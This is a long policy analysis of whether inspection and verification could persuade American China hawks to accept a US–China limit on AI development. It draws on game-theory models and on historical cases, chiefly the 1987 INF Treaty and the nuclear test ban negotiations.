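In May 2026 Sacks dismissed an "FDA for AI", a regulator modeled on the Food and Drug Administration, as a solution to a problem he didn't think the country had (Fox Business' *Ex-White House AI czar says US, China could find AI common ground*). By September, according to Sinha in The New Indian Express, he was arguing that the leading American labs needed nobody's permission to slow down and that legal liability already made them pay for misaligned AI. Inspection doesn't answer this objection, because someone who thinks the market handles the danger sees no need for a treaty.

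He is open to some agreements with China. In the same May interview, he said the US and China might agree on cyber standards, because neither wants "rogue actors" to use AI for dangerous purposes. He also cited the two countries' 2024 understanding on keeping AI away from nuclear weapons as a success.

R Street likewise supports voluntary norms and a crisis line but opposes binding limits. It lists "verifiable metrics" among the things American negotiators must avoid, partly because Treasury officials would be negotiating them without technical knowledge. Still, an advocate who offers R Street a limit with verifiable metrics is offering something it has already asked Washington to reject.

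### What they would sign if inspection were perfect

Dodge and Hochberg probably wouldn't support any agreement, because they think the two countries' goals fundamentally conflict and only unilateral American pressure can work. R Street would support a hotline agreement, which needs no inspection. Sacks might support a deal on cyber standards but would probably reject a training cap.

McGuire is the most promising audience for the pitch. He says the danger of terrorists using AI to build biological weapons will eventually require cooperation with China, and he wants to create the conditions for an agreement. He thinks China would not comply now, because it believes it can catch up and does not fear punishment. Once the American lead was large enough, he argues, Beijing would "fear detection and reprisal" by a country with superior AI models. He therefore expects verification to become possible,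 though he calls it impossible today and does not say how better models would detect a secret project. Advocates of starting research before a deal could fairly ask him why Washington can't develop those detection methods now.

So the first premise doesn't hold for hawks in general. It comes closest to holding for McGuire, but even he wants detection backed by the threat of reprisal.

### When information is enough

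An example with invented numbers shows why the threat matters. Two countries each choose whether to limit AI development or race. The table gives one country's payoff, and the other faces the same choice.

| This country's choice | The other limits | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 2 or 4 | 1 |

Suppose first that racing alone is worth 2. Let p be the probability that the other country complies. Limiting is then worth 3p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Limiting is better once p is above 50%. Neither country wants to cheat a partner that complies, since 3 is more than 2, but each fears being the only one to comply. This is the case that suits the pitch to hawks, because inspectors who give both sides enough confidence that the other will comply can make the agreement work, even without a planned punishment.

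Now suppose that racing alone is worth 4, perhaps because the winner would dominate the other country for good. The expected value of racing is then 4p + (1 − p), or 1 + 3p, which is always 1 more than that of limiting. A country in this position races no matter how sure it is that its partner is honest, so proof of honesty doesn't help. It only makes racing more attractive, because racing is worth the most when the partner is honest.

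Inspection can still work here, but only as part of a threat to respond to cheating. Suppose the other side detects a cheater and responds with probability q, and the response cuts the cheater's payoff from 4 to 1. Cheating an honest partner then pays 4 − 3q on average. Complying pays 3, so cheating is no better once q is at least one third.

A q of one third is harder to reach than it sounds because q depends on both detection and response. If inspectors catch 90% of violations but the government acts on only 30% of what they report, q is 27% and cheating is worthwhile. In Dodge and Hochberg's main historical example, the other parties to the Versailles Treaty knew that Germany was violating it but did nothing effective. Detection was good, but q was close to zero because of the weak response, so better inspectors would not have helped.

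A late response also raises the required q. If the cheater still ends up with 2, q must be at least one half, and if it ends up with more than 3, no amount of inspection will deter it. Nitze's requirement of timely detection was meant to solve this problem. Doubts about the partner raise the required q as well, because a country that may be cheated anyway loses less by cheating. p times q must then be at least one third. A country that is 50% confident in its partner will comply only if q is at least two thirds, and one that is less than a third confident will not comply even if detection and response are certain.

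All of this assumes that both countries prefer mutual limits to a race. A hawk who expects America to win might value a race at 3.5 and mutual limits at 3. He would reject limits even if he were certain that China would keep them. The usual threat against American cheating, that China would resume racing, would not deter him either, because he would rather race. Dodge and Hochberg seem to hold this view. To change their minds, an advocate has to argue about the danger of AI or America's chances of winning before inspection becomes relevant.

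### What a wider lead does

Nobody knows the real payoffs, but *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that derives them from a few quantities. Sinha used this preprint, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, against Amodei. In the model, two states choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing to make it safe. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a safe rival is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage and runs from 0 to 1. If either state loses control, both lose C, which can be much greater than 1. A racing state moves faster, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control.

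The model produces four "worlds". In Safe Harmony, each state pauses whatever the other does. In Trust, each pauses if it expects the other to, as in the example above where racing alone yields 2. In Preemption, both race, which includes the case where racing alone yields 4. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races. Roussel and colleagues leave verification out of the model and mention the lack of it only in a footnote, as a further obstacle to a moratorium, but their four worlds can still show where it would help.

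A state keeps to a mutual pause if

C ≥ [W / (1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−(1 − s)/σ)) × (the rival's chance of winning) − 1

Here s is the 85% chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe, and σ measures how uncertain the race is. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, two of the values Roussel and colleagues plot, two equal states each have a threshold of about 1.6. Suppose the harm from losing control is 2. Both states would then keep to a pause if each trusted the other to, and both would race if neither did. This is the Trust world, and inspection could give each state the assurance it lacks.

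When one state has a lead that makes it 88% likely to win if both pause, the laggard's threshold rises to about 3.6, so a cost of 2 no longer holds it back. The laggard will probably lose if it pauses, and with W = 1 losing is worth nothing, so it races. The leader pauses even if the laggard races, because it has a good chance of winning without taking the risk. The wider lead moves the two states from Trust to Subversion, where assurance is useless because the laggard wants to cheat even an honest leader.

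This counts against McGuire's plan to widen the lead before negotiating, but does not refute it, because the model contains no reprisals and fear of reprisal is half of his case. He also expects China to want a deal that would constrain superior American AI systems. In the model, a pause constrains the leader very little, because the leader still wins most of the time.

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, gives some support to McGuire's side. He models a follower that starts six months behind and makes most of its early progress by picking up ideas from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy, so it needs about 12 months to catch up. A second follower, also six months behind but with as much compute as the leader, catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Keeping chips out of China would therefore make a deal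 easier to enforce, even if it also made China less willing to sign one.

Hawks could reasonably ask how long a verified pause would stay safe. Gan's main finding is that the time for a response shrinks during a pause. Both countries keep adding compute, so a country that broke the pause two years in would catch up in under six months. In his example, monitoring is worth its cost only while the other side has at least 6.9 months to respond, which it no longer has after month 18.9. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8, while at double the cost it would never be worth starting. Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, calls for a five-year pause. Gan calls his numbers illustrative. His cost of monitoring leaves out the exposure of secrets, and including it would presumably shorten the agreement further.

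The rivalry framing also matters in these models. Sinha points out in The New Indian Express that talk like Trump's, or Bessent's remark that "nothing else would matter" if China led, in effect sets W at its maximum, where agreement is hardest. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, the threshold for two equal states falls from about 1.6 to about 0.8. Advocates who stress the stakes of beating China may persuade hawks to listen, but they also strengthen the belief that makes limits irrational for both countries.

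### Who can sell an agreement

Even an open-minded hawk has to decide whether to believe the people who say inspection works. Research on Cold War treaties suggests that who those people are matters a lot.

Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, model a president who needs the vote of a wavering senator. The president knows whether the adversary is likely to comply and how good the monitoring is, but the senator does not. A hawkish president's signature reassures the senator, because a hawk would not sign an unsafe deal. A very dovish president might cut weapons even if the adversary did not, so the senator learns little from his signature and looks instead to a colleague who specializes in defense.

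The specialist knows what the president knows and is usually more hawkish than the rest of the Senate, so he can demand a concession in return for his endorsement. This concession, called the ratification premium, is typically more military spending in areas that the treaty doesn't cover. The wavering senator can trust the endorsement even knowing that the president made a concession to get it, because the specialist would have demanded a larger one for an unsafe treaty.

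Kreps and colleagues compared two pairs of treaties, each with one Republican and one Democratic president. Nixon got the first SALT agreements through Congress easily. Carter nearly won support for the second by offering more defense spending, until a series of crises made the Soviet Union look more dangerous and the concessions needed for approval too large. George W. Bush had no trouble with the Moscow Treaty of 2002, while Obama had to agree to a major modernization of the nuclear arsenal to get New START approved. In their list of 15 major treaties with Moscow since 1945, all nine that Republican presidents signed won approval, compared with four of the six that Democrats signed. The difference is not statistically significant, and Kreps and colleagues base their argument more on the bargaining in the paired cases.

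Republican senators seem to have cared more about who signed an arms control treaty than about whether it allowed inspections, which suggests that verification may not win over China hawks. Every Republican senator who voted on the 2002 Moscow Treaty supported it, although it had no verification provisions, whereas only 32% supported the 2010 New START treaty, which allowed on-site inspections. The politics of the two years differed in many ways, however, and Kreps and colleagues expect growing polarization to make ratification harder for Democratic presidents in particular.

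In this model, a promise of good inspection persuades no one by itself, because most senators cannot judge whether it is true. Someone hawks already trust has to vouch for it. McGuire would be a much more convincing witness than Amodei or the researchers who want a moratorium, but he would probably want tighter chip controls in return. Kreps and colleagues note that Moscow does not seem to have objected when Carter and Obama offered more defense spending, but Beijing objects to chip controls at almost every opportunity. A concession that wins over an American hawk could therefore lead Beijing to abandon the negotiations.

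The public also gives hawks more leeway. In *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, Mattes and Weeks (2019) ran survey experiments in which leaders with different reputations pursued the same policy. According to Good Authority, respondents read about a fictional President Richards who either made a peaceful gesture toward China or kept the status quo. They rated his performance, learned whether China had reciprocated or taken advantage of the gesture, and rated him again. Respondents disliked peaceful gestures from any president, but they punished doves much more than hawks. Mattes and Weeks also found that voters saw a hawk who sought peace as a moderate. The experiments support the view that public reaction to a policy depends on who proposes it, but they did not test whether inspection would make a peaceful gesture more popular.

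These studies give some support to Hausenloy's plan to persuade Trump and ignore the other hawks. If Trump signed a limit, many Republicans would take his signature as evidence that it was safe, while a Democratic president who proposed the same text would have to earn that trust.

But a deal takes more than a president's credibility at home. Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, argues that hawks have an advantage only where leaders answer to voters. A leader who faces no real election doesn't need to reassure the public, so what matters is whether he wants an agreement. Goldfien tests this on the end of the Cold War, when Reagan, an elected hawk, dealt with Gorbachev, an unelected dove, and on the peace between Egypt and Israel, where Menachem Begin was the elected hawk and Anwar Sadat the unelected dove. Reagan's reputation helped him at home, and Gorbachev's eagerness for a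 deal made him an attractive partner. If Goldfien is right, advocates who cite Reagan to American hawks are leaving out a condition, since they would also need a Chinese leader who wants the agreement.

### What the polls measure

Roussel and colleagues cite polls to show that the public is worried about AI. In a Future of Life Institute poll, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Two of the preprint's authors are affiliated with the institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction.

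These polls measure concern about AI. As Roussel and colleagues report them, none covers inspection or an agreement with China, so they cannot show whether "verify, don't trust" persuades anyone. Someone who wants superintelligence delayed until it is safe may still oppose letting Chinese inspectors into an American data center.

Public support may also matter less than it seems. Just before the Senate voted on New START, a Pew survey found that most Americans supported the treaty, but 83% had heard little or nothing about it. An experiment on congressional staff or defense specialists would be more useful. Researchers could describe the same US–China limit to everyone and randomly vary whether it came with no inspection, inspection in China only, or inspection in both countries, and whether it preserved the American lead. If inspection raised support among hawks only when the lead was safe,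 fear of cheating would not be their deciding objection. If support fell when inspection extended to America, the fear of losing secrets would be stronger than the pitch assumes.

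## How a demand for inspection led to the 1987 missile treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty is the best historical evidence for the verify-first approach. President Reagan, whom hawks trusted, demanded inspections, Moscow accepted them, and the Senate approved the treaty 93 to 5. But some American hard-liners had hoped Moscow would refuse the inspections, and Washington withdrew part of its own demand when Moscow seemed likely to agree.

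### The zero option

In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could hit most Western European capitals from deep inside Soviet territory. NATO responded in December 1979 with a plan to negotiate limits on such missiles while preparing to deploy 572 American ones in Europe. These would be 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles.

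On November 18, 1981, Reagan offered to cancel the deployment if the Soviet Union dismantled all its missiles of this type. Under this "zero option", Moscow would give up existing weapons in return for a US promise not to deploy new ones. In ADST's *Paul Nitze and A Walk in the Woods* (2016), a diplomat recalls that people saw the proposal as "an attempt to sabotage the negotiations". The proposal's champion was Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense whom Time magazine described as the administration's most tenacious hard-liner.

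*The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* (Bohlen, Burns and colleagues, 2012) finds that people supported the proposal for different reasons. Some wanted to win over the European public, because they thought Moscow would not bargain seriously while the American missiles were only planned. Others thought that zero would be the best outcome for NATO's security. A third group seems to have liked the proposal because Moscow would probably reject it. Reagan liked its simplicity and the prospect of eliminating a class of nuclear weapons.

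Perle's later comments do not make clear what he originally expected. In an interview with WGBH, he said Washington had made "a foolish mistake" when it briefly agreed to let Moscow keep some of the missiles in Asia, and he was pleased that the final treaty banned those too. He may have wanted zero all along, or come to like it once it was achievable. Moscow could accept the public offer regardless of what he expected.

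Moscow rejected it at first. Soviet leaders apparently hoped that European protesters would stop the deployment, and their negotiators walked out when the first Pershing IIs reached West Germany in November 1983. Talks resumed in March 1985, the month Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. Over the next two years he stopped asking for compensation for British and French nuclear weapons, offered to remove all the missiles from Europe, and in July 1987 accepted a worldwide ban that also covered shorter-range missiles.

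The most important step may have been the Politburo's decision in February 1987 to stop tying the missile talks to the disputes over long-range weapons and missile defense. In documents published by the National Security Archive (2019), Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev argued for this mainly by discussing American politics. Reagan was weak after the Iran-Contra scandal, and Yakovlev thought only a major new initiative would make his administration negotiate seriously before it left office.

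### Washington's second thoughts about inspectors

The United States presented its inspection plan in March 1987. Each side would station about 200 people at six to 14 of the other's missile facilities. Each could also demand to visit any suspect site on short notice, and the other would have no right to refuse. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Unveils Plan to Verify Missile Cuts*, an official conceded that the Soviets could in principle ask to see CIA headquarters. He expected them not to, because the Americans would then ask to see the headquarters of the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service. Few American officials thought the Kremlin would accept the whole plan.

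In April Gorbachev offered Secretary of State George Shultz a verification regime that, according to the National Security Archive, went further than the United States was prepared to go. Bohlen and colleagues write instead that the Soviets claimed to be as keen on verification as the Americans but offered no concrete ideas and often tried to weaken American ones. Both accounts could be accurate if Gorbachev endorsed inspection in principle while his negotiators resisted the details.

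The endorsement worried Washington. In late August American negotiators dropped the demand for permanent inspectors at missile plants and sharply limited short-notice visits. According to officials cited in the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. to Seek Limits for On-Site Arms Verification, Officials Say*, the main reason was opposition from American intelligence agencies and European allies. The CIA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Department of Energy wanted to keep Soviet inspectors away from places where they might see intelligence equipment or nuclear weapon technology. Britain and West Germany worried about military bases near the American missile sites.

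The administration publicly denied softening its position. Its spokesmen argued that a total ban is easier to check than the plan until July, which was a limit of 100 warheads. "It is easier to detect cheating if there are no missiles around, obviously," one of them said, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty*. This is a good argument, but the administration probably had other reasons too. In the same article, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger worried that Moscow would use inspections to acquire American technology.

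Time reported that some hard-liners had seen the strict demands as a way to make Moscow reject an agreement. "Nobody thought seriously about what the impact on us would be," said Jack Mendelsohn of the Arms Control Association, a private group. Other conservatives had taken the demands at face value and were angry at the retreat. James Hackett of the Heritage Foundation complained that the new plan did not guarantee that the Soviets wouldn't cheat, and Senator Orrin Hatch predicted a "hue and cry" for stronger measures.

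American negotiators revived one of the abandoned demands within three months. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk assembled both the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, and the SS-25, a long-range missile it would not ban. The first stages of the two missiles were nearly identical, so satellites could not tell them apart. The Americans insisted on watching the plant and offered access to an American plant in return. The Soviets "thought we were just bluffing", a senior official said in *San Diego Plant Apparently Included* (Los Angeles Times, 1987), and agreed only in the final minutes of the negotiations in November. They eventually chose a plant in Magna, Utah. Bohlen and colleagues see no comparable verification problem there, but the Soviets wanted the inspections to look equal.

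### What the treaty checked

The treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The two governments first exchanged data on how many missiles and launchers they had and where they kept them. Inspectors then checked the data in several ways:

- **Baseline inspections** compared the declared numbers with what was actually at each site. The American inspection agency had 60 days in the summer of 1988 to visit 133 Soviet facilities, its director recalled in a talk published by the National Academies Press.
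- **Elimination inspections** let each side watch the other destroy its missiles.
- **Closeout inspections** confirmed that a site no longer had any missiles or treaty-related activity.
- **Short-notice inspections** checked that the missiles had not returned. Each side could make 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and ten a year for the last five.
- **Continuous monitoring** put inspectors at the gates of the plants in Votkinsk and Magna, where they watched what came out. They had no access to the production areas.

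The Federation of American Scientists counted the inspections up to June 1994:

| Type of inspection | By the US at former Soviet sites | By the Soviet Union or Russia at US sites |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 117 | 34 |
| Elimination | 137 | 109 |
| Closeout | 100 | 27 |
| Short-notice | 105 | 105 |
| Continuous monitoring | 290 | 279 |
| Total | 749 | 554 |

By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles, more than twice the 846 destroyed by the United States. The Soviet Union also had to let in more inspectors because it had more sites to check.

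At some SS-25 bases where inspectors had no right to go, the Soviets also agreed to open the missile shelters within hours of an American request and roll the missiles outside for satellites to photograph.

The treaty had two large gaps. Inspectors on short-notice visits could go only to places that had been associated with the banned missiles, so they could not search an ordinary warehouse elsewhere for missiles. The treaty also did not require either side to destroy its warheads, which could be reused in other weapons.

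### The Senate debate

Senator Jesse Helms, who led the opposition, concentrated on the first gap. The Soviet Union had declared about 650 SS-20s. A New York City Tribune story in the CIA file reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency believed it had 1,000 to 1,200, and that a draft estimate for the whole intelligence community put the number at 950. If the draft was right, Moscow could hide 300 missiles. The CIA and the State Department had previously estimated 550 to 600, fewer than Moscow declared, and thought the declaration was substantially honest.

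Inspectors could not settle this argument, because they could not search the whole Soviet Union. According to the Tribune, most major internal studies had found that the United States had very little ability to find mobile missiles that Moscow wanted to hide. The administration fell back on its standard of effective verification. Weinberger, who had left office by then, repeated to senators Nitze's point that hidden missiles would soon become unreliable.

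The Los Angeles Times' *To Catch a Treaty Cheater*, a commentary from January 1988, raised a different problem. Satellites and other intelligence would presumably prompt a short-notice visit. If the inspectors then found nothing, Washington might be reassured, or it might conclude that the Soviets had hidden the evidence, so an inspection would do little to reassure anyone already convinced of the cheating.

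Many of the treaty's critics would have opposed it even with better inspections. An opinion article in the same CIA file lists 11 objections, and only one is that verification would fail. The article concedes that the treaty probably had the most effective verification ever. It also complains that the treaty would remove the Pershing II, the weapon the Soviets feared most, while leaving Soviet conventional forces in place, and that Washington had no plan to enforce compliance. The Christian Science Monitor reported that critics seemed to be using the hearings to influence the next treaty, on long-range missiles.

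Helms and his allies proposed ten changes to the treaty text, and none won more than 26 votes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Conservatives Rebuffed in Senate as Bid to Amend INF Treaty Text Fails*. Some addressed central issues of verification. Senator Malcolm Wallop wanted to ban any missile stage that looked like a stage of a prohibited missile, which would have removed the ambiguity at Votkinsk. The Senate set his amendment aside by 68 votes to 26, according to Voteview, an archive of congressional votes. Helms wanted to delay the treaty until the president certified that the Soviet SS-20 figures were accurate, and lost by 81 to 13.

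The Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5 on May 27, 1988. The five opponents were the Republicans Helms, Wallop, Gordon Humphrey and Steve Symms, and the conservative Democrat Ernest Hollings. Supporters had expected about ten votes against, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Approves INF Treaty, 93-5*. Hatch voted for the treaty despite his complaints about inspection. Senator Larry Pressler, who had opposed it in committee, also voted for it.

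Supporters gave many reasons for the treaty. Nitze said that it removed a threat to Europe and that its verification was effective. The American ambassador to West Germany pointed to the European allies, who had supported American policy for years despite strong peace movements in their own countries. Henry Kissinger reportedly thought the treaty badly flawed but worth ratifying because rejection would undermine NATO. Senator Alan Cranston, a Democrat, said it was "not a substantively significant treaty" but laid the foundation for larger cuts. Senators may have had motives they didn't state publicly, but these arguments suggest that inspection helped supporters answer an objection more than it gave them a reason to want the treaty.

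### The violation and the American withdrawal

The treaty's on-site inspections ended in May 2001, ten years after the last missile was destroyed, but the ban itself had no end date (The Foreign Service Journal, 2020). In 2012, Bohlen and colleagues thought Russia had little need for the banned missiles because it had plenty of other nuclear weapons.

From at least 2013, the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty, and Russia accused the United States in return, according to NTI's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet*. The American charge concerned the SSC-8, a ground-launched cruise missile that Russia had begun to deploy by the time Trump took office in 2017. In New Paradigms Forum's *The INF Treaty's Two Ghosts*, a former official of Trump's National Security Council complains that the Obama administration did no more than "wag its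 finger" while Russia took the missile from flight tests to deployment.

New inspections might not have helped. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2018) argued that they could work only if both governments agreed beforehand that Russia would show inspectors the missile and that the result would end the dispute. According to Russian officials, Washington was insisting that Russia first admit its guilt. Some Americans wanted to leave the treaty anyway. John Bolton, a former Bush administration official, had called for withdrawal in 2011 unless the treaty was extended to countries such as China, which was free to build the missiles that the United States and Russia had given up.

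Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would withdraw from the treaty, citing Russia's noncompliance as a key factor. The treaty ended on August 2, 2019. Its history supports hawks who worry more about enforcement than detection. The United States identified what it considered a violation without any right to inspect, but for years found no way to bring Russia back into compliance. Still, the treaty achieved a lot for an agreement between rivals, eliminating 2,692 missiles and keeping the ban in force for decades.

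### Which causes an AI agreement could reproduce

Bohlen and colleagues give six reasons for the treaty's success: political change, NATO's unity, terms that met both sides' security interests, the long-range weapons each side kept, innovations such as inspection, and skillful diplomacy. One case can't show how much each mattered, but the order of events gives some clues.

The change in Soviet policy probably best explains the treaty's timing. Washington offered the zero option in 1981, and Moscow accepted essentially the same idea six years later. Gorbachev already wanted a deal, and once he had secured the removal of all the American missiles, his negotiators recognized that they could not get the treaty without accepting most of Washington's verification demands. Advocates of an AI agreement can write inspection into a draft, but doing so will not give Beijing a reason to want the underlying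 limit.

American pressure also played a part. Bohlen and colleagues doubt that the talks would have gone the same way without the Pershing IIs, which Soviet leaders feared could reach Moscow within minutes. Hawks such as McGuire can reasonably cite this as a reason to put pressure on China before negotiating. But Reagan had offered from the beginning to trade the missiles away, whereas McGuire wants to keep chip controls out of the talks, so China could not get them lifted by agreeing to a limit.

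Inspection was probably necessary for ratification. Bohlen and colleagues consider it essential to the Senate's support, and American negotiators would not have signed without it. But most senators do not seem to have needed the strictest version. In August the administration gave up "anytime, anywhere" visits, and although conservatives complained, only five senators voted against the treaty. A treaty without inspectors might still have failed, since Reagan might have struggled to defend one after years of accusing Moscow of cheating.

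An AI agreement can copy much of the 1987 treaty's inspection system. Governments could declare their chips, let inspectors count them, and allow monitors at chip factories, like those the United States placed at Votkinsk. But Scher and colleagues would also give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips, which is more intrusive than watching a factory gate. The American intelligence agencies that rejected Soviet visitors in 1987 would probably object to Chinese inspectors in data centers that do classified work.

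The effect of Reagan's standing with conservatives is harder to separate from that of inspection, because the same treaty had both. He overruled Weinberger, who wanted to keep some non-nuclear missiles, and defended the treaty against critics on the right. This fits the research on why hawkish presidents find it easier to get treaties ratified. Trump might be able to do the same for an AI limit, but he would have to want one, as Reagan wanted to eliminate the missiles. Trump has been reluctant to accept even new guardrails.

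Verification was easier because the treaty banned a whole class of missiles, a feature most AI proposals cannot reproduce. After 1991, a single SS-20 anywhere would have been a violation. A cap on training would leave chips in use for permitted work, so inspectors at every large data center would face something like the Votkinsk problem, having to distinguish permitted from prohibited computing on the same machines. A ban on all large clusters would be easier to check but much more expensive, because businesses and governments use them for many other things. Secret AI work also doesn't require flight tests or visible bases, which were central to Nitze's argument that hidden missiles would soon lose their value.

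Finally, both sides could survive a mistake. The two countries still had roughly 24,000 long-range warheads between them, and NATO planned to keep about 4,000 nuclear warheads in Europe. Even if Helms was right about 300 hidden SS-20s, they would not have let the Soviet Union defeat the United States, so a senator could accept imperfect inspection. Hawks who believe that a secret AI project could give China a decisive and permanent advantage have no comparable protection against cheating, and they would need much better verification than Reagan did.

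## Nuclear test bans and the Iran deal, where inspection did not settle the matter

The INF Treaty suggests that a demand for inspection can help an agreement through the Senate. Talks on nuclear testing went much worse. From 1958 American governments asked for better ways to check a ban on all tests, but the 1996 treaty banning them has never entered into force. Disputes over verification caused some of this delay, but it is hard to say how much, because many people who doubted the monitoring also wanted to keep testing.

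### Three inspections or seven

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests in October 1958. Public fear of radioactive fallout had grown after an American test in 1954 contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of its crew. Other countries could easily detect tests in the atmosphere, but from a distance they could detect a well-contained underground test only by its tremor, and a small earthquake produces a similar one. The Americans therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors.

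Washington also wanted controls in place before it gave up testing. According to Krass, the Americans saw a promise to disarm without adequate control as an empty gesture, while the Soviets saw inspection without disarmament as espionage.

Western and Soviet experts had very little data when they met in Geneva in July 1958, because only one underground nuclear test had taken place, according to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996). The Soviets proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts. Two American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 to identify 90% of seismic events as small as one kiloton, the force of 1,000 tons of TNT. The conference settled on a British plan for 160 to 170 posts, which would identify 90% of events of five kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to look into the rest, which the Soviets expected to number about 20 a year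 and the Americans about 100.

In January 1959 the Americans reported that new tests in Nevada had made it look harder to tell explosions from earthquakes. For an explosion of a given size, there might be ten to fifteen times as many comparable earthquakes as the experts had assumed. The revision came from new measurements, but it must have looked to the Soviets like a change of terms.

The two sides then bargained over the number of inspections. According to a chronology in TIME, the United States proposed 20 a year in August 1960 and the Soviet Union proposed three. Moscow withdrew its offer in November 1961, saying that the West wanted to send in "NATO spies". A year later, after the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy accepting two to four, which he believed the American negotiator Arthur Dean had offered. Dean insisted that he had said eight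 to ten. No interpreter had been present, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an official digest of the American documents. By February 1963 Washington was asking for seven and Moscow would accept two or three.

Seismology could not show that seven inspections a year were enough and three too few. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article that draws warnings for AI from the episode, describes each number as a political judgment about how much uncertainty a government should accept. Rough arithmetic supports this. If there were 100 unexplained tremors a year and inspectors chose among them at random, seven visits would have a 7% chance of catching a single secret test, and three visits a 3% chance. Real inspectors would choose more cleverly, but both figures are far from certainty.

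Kennedy seems to have wanted a ban, but he also saw a tactical use for inspections. In 1962 Britain proposed a plan with fewer inspections than the American one. Kennedy was fairly sure that Moscow would reject any plan that included inspections, so he considered supporting the British plan and letting the Soviets take the blame. Moscow did reject it.

In July 1963 Khrushchev refused all inspections. The negotiators turned to a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and finished it within two weeks. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspectors. The Senate approved this Limited Test Ban Treaty by 80 votes to 19. According to ADST (2016), Western governments would not accept a complete ban on Khrushchev's terms because they thought a treaty without rigorous controls would set a bad precedent.

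Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week. Richards and Zavales judge that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor a complete ban as well as Washington had wanted in 1963, even without the network that experts had recommended. That network would have made monitoring about ten times better still. The complete ban nevertheless took another quarter of a century. A ban with three inspections would have been a gamble in 1963, but the risk would have shrunk as the science improved.

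The dispute over the number of inspections was probably not the only obstacle. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Defense Department had pressed for more testing since the start of Kennedy's term, and a Soviet negotiator said that his country had resumed testing because the United States was ahead. Kennedy might also have lost the Senate's support if he had accepted a complete ban with three inspections.

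### Sixteen years for the threshold treaty

In July 1974 President Nixon and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. The American arms control agency had recommended 75. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger insisted on at least 150, probably to protect the American weapons program, according to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993).

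Any seismic station in the world can detect an explosion that large, but measuring its yield from thousands of kilometers away is difficult. Analysts measure the strength of the seismic waves, then convert it into an explosive yield with a formula based on tests of known size. The American formula relied heavily on tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens the waves. The rock under the Soviet sites weakens them much less, so the same bomb produces a stronger signal there. In 1965 the formula gave an estimate of 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska.

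The negotiators knew about this problem. Ifft, who was deputy head of the American team, recalls in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that scientists from both countries debated it at a blackboard and wrote the whole treaty in five weeks. The two countries agreed to tell each other the true size of some past tests, along with details of the local rock, so that each could correct its formula, but only when they ratified the treaty. Senators hesitated to ratify because they doubted that the United States could measure Soviet tests accurately, and without ratification the United States did not get the data that would have improved its measurements. The two countries finally exchanged the data in June 1988.

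Verification explains only part of the delay. President Carter withdrew the treaty from the Senate because he wanted a complete test ban and feared that opponents would use the vote to attach conditions that would block one. He did not get his ban, partly because of strong opposition within his administration, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. Meanwhile, both governments said they were keeping to the 150-kiloton limit.

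From 1976, the Air Force unit that monitors foreign tests reported Soviet explosions well above the limit. Its scientific panel agreed the next year that the estimates needed a correction for Soviet geology. To avoid missing a violation, the panel recommended a correction about half as large as the data suggested. The smaller correction made legal tests near the limit look illegal. Between 1981 and 1990, the executive branch repeatedly accused Moscow of "likely" violations.

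American officials also described their measurements as accurate to within a "factor of two". For a true yield of 150 kilotons, this means that 95% of the estimates would fall between 75 and 300. Van der Vink and Paine point out that seismologists could do better by combining several kinds of wave. If each method has an uncertainty factor K, and the errors are independent, then Z methods together have a factor of

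F = e^(ln K / √Z)

The table applies this to a 150-kiloton test and adds CORRTEX, an on-site method that Reagan's administration preferred.

| Method | Uncertainty factor | Where 95% of estimates would fall (kilotons) |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of seismic wave | 2.0 | 75 to 300 |
| Two kinds | 1.6 | about 90 to 245 |
| Three kinds | 1.5 | about 100 to 225 |
| CORRTEX, as claimed | 1.3 | about 115 to 195 |

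A Defense Department witness told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been 300. Van der Vink and Paine reply that a 300-kiloton test would look legal less than one time in 40. On the same assumptions, a 200-kiloton test would look legal about one time in five, but five such tests would all look legal less than one time in 2,000, so a government planning a series of illegal tests could not count on escaping notice.

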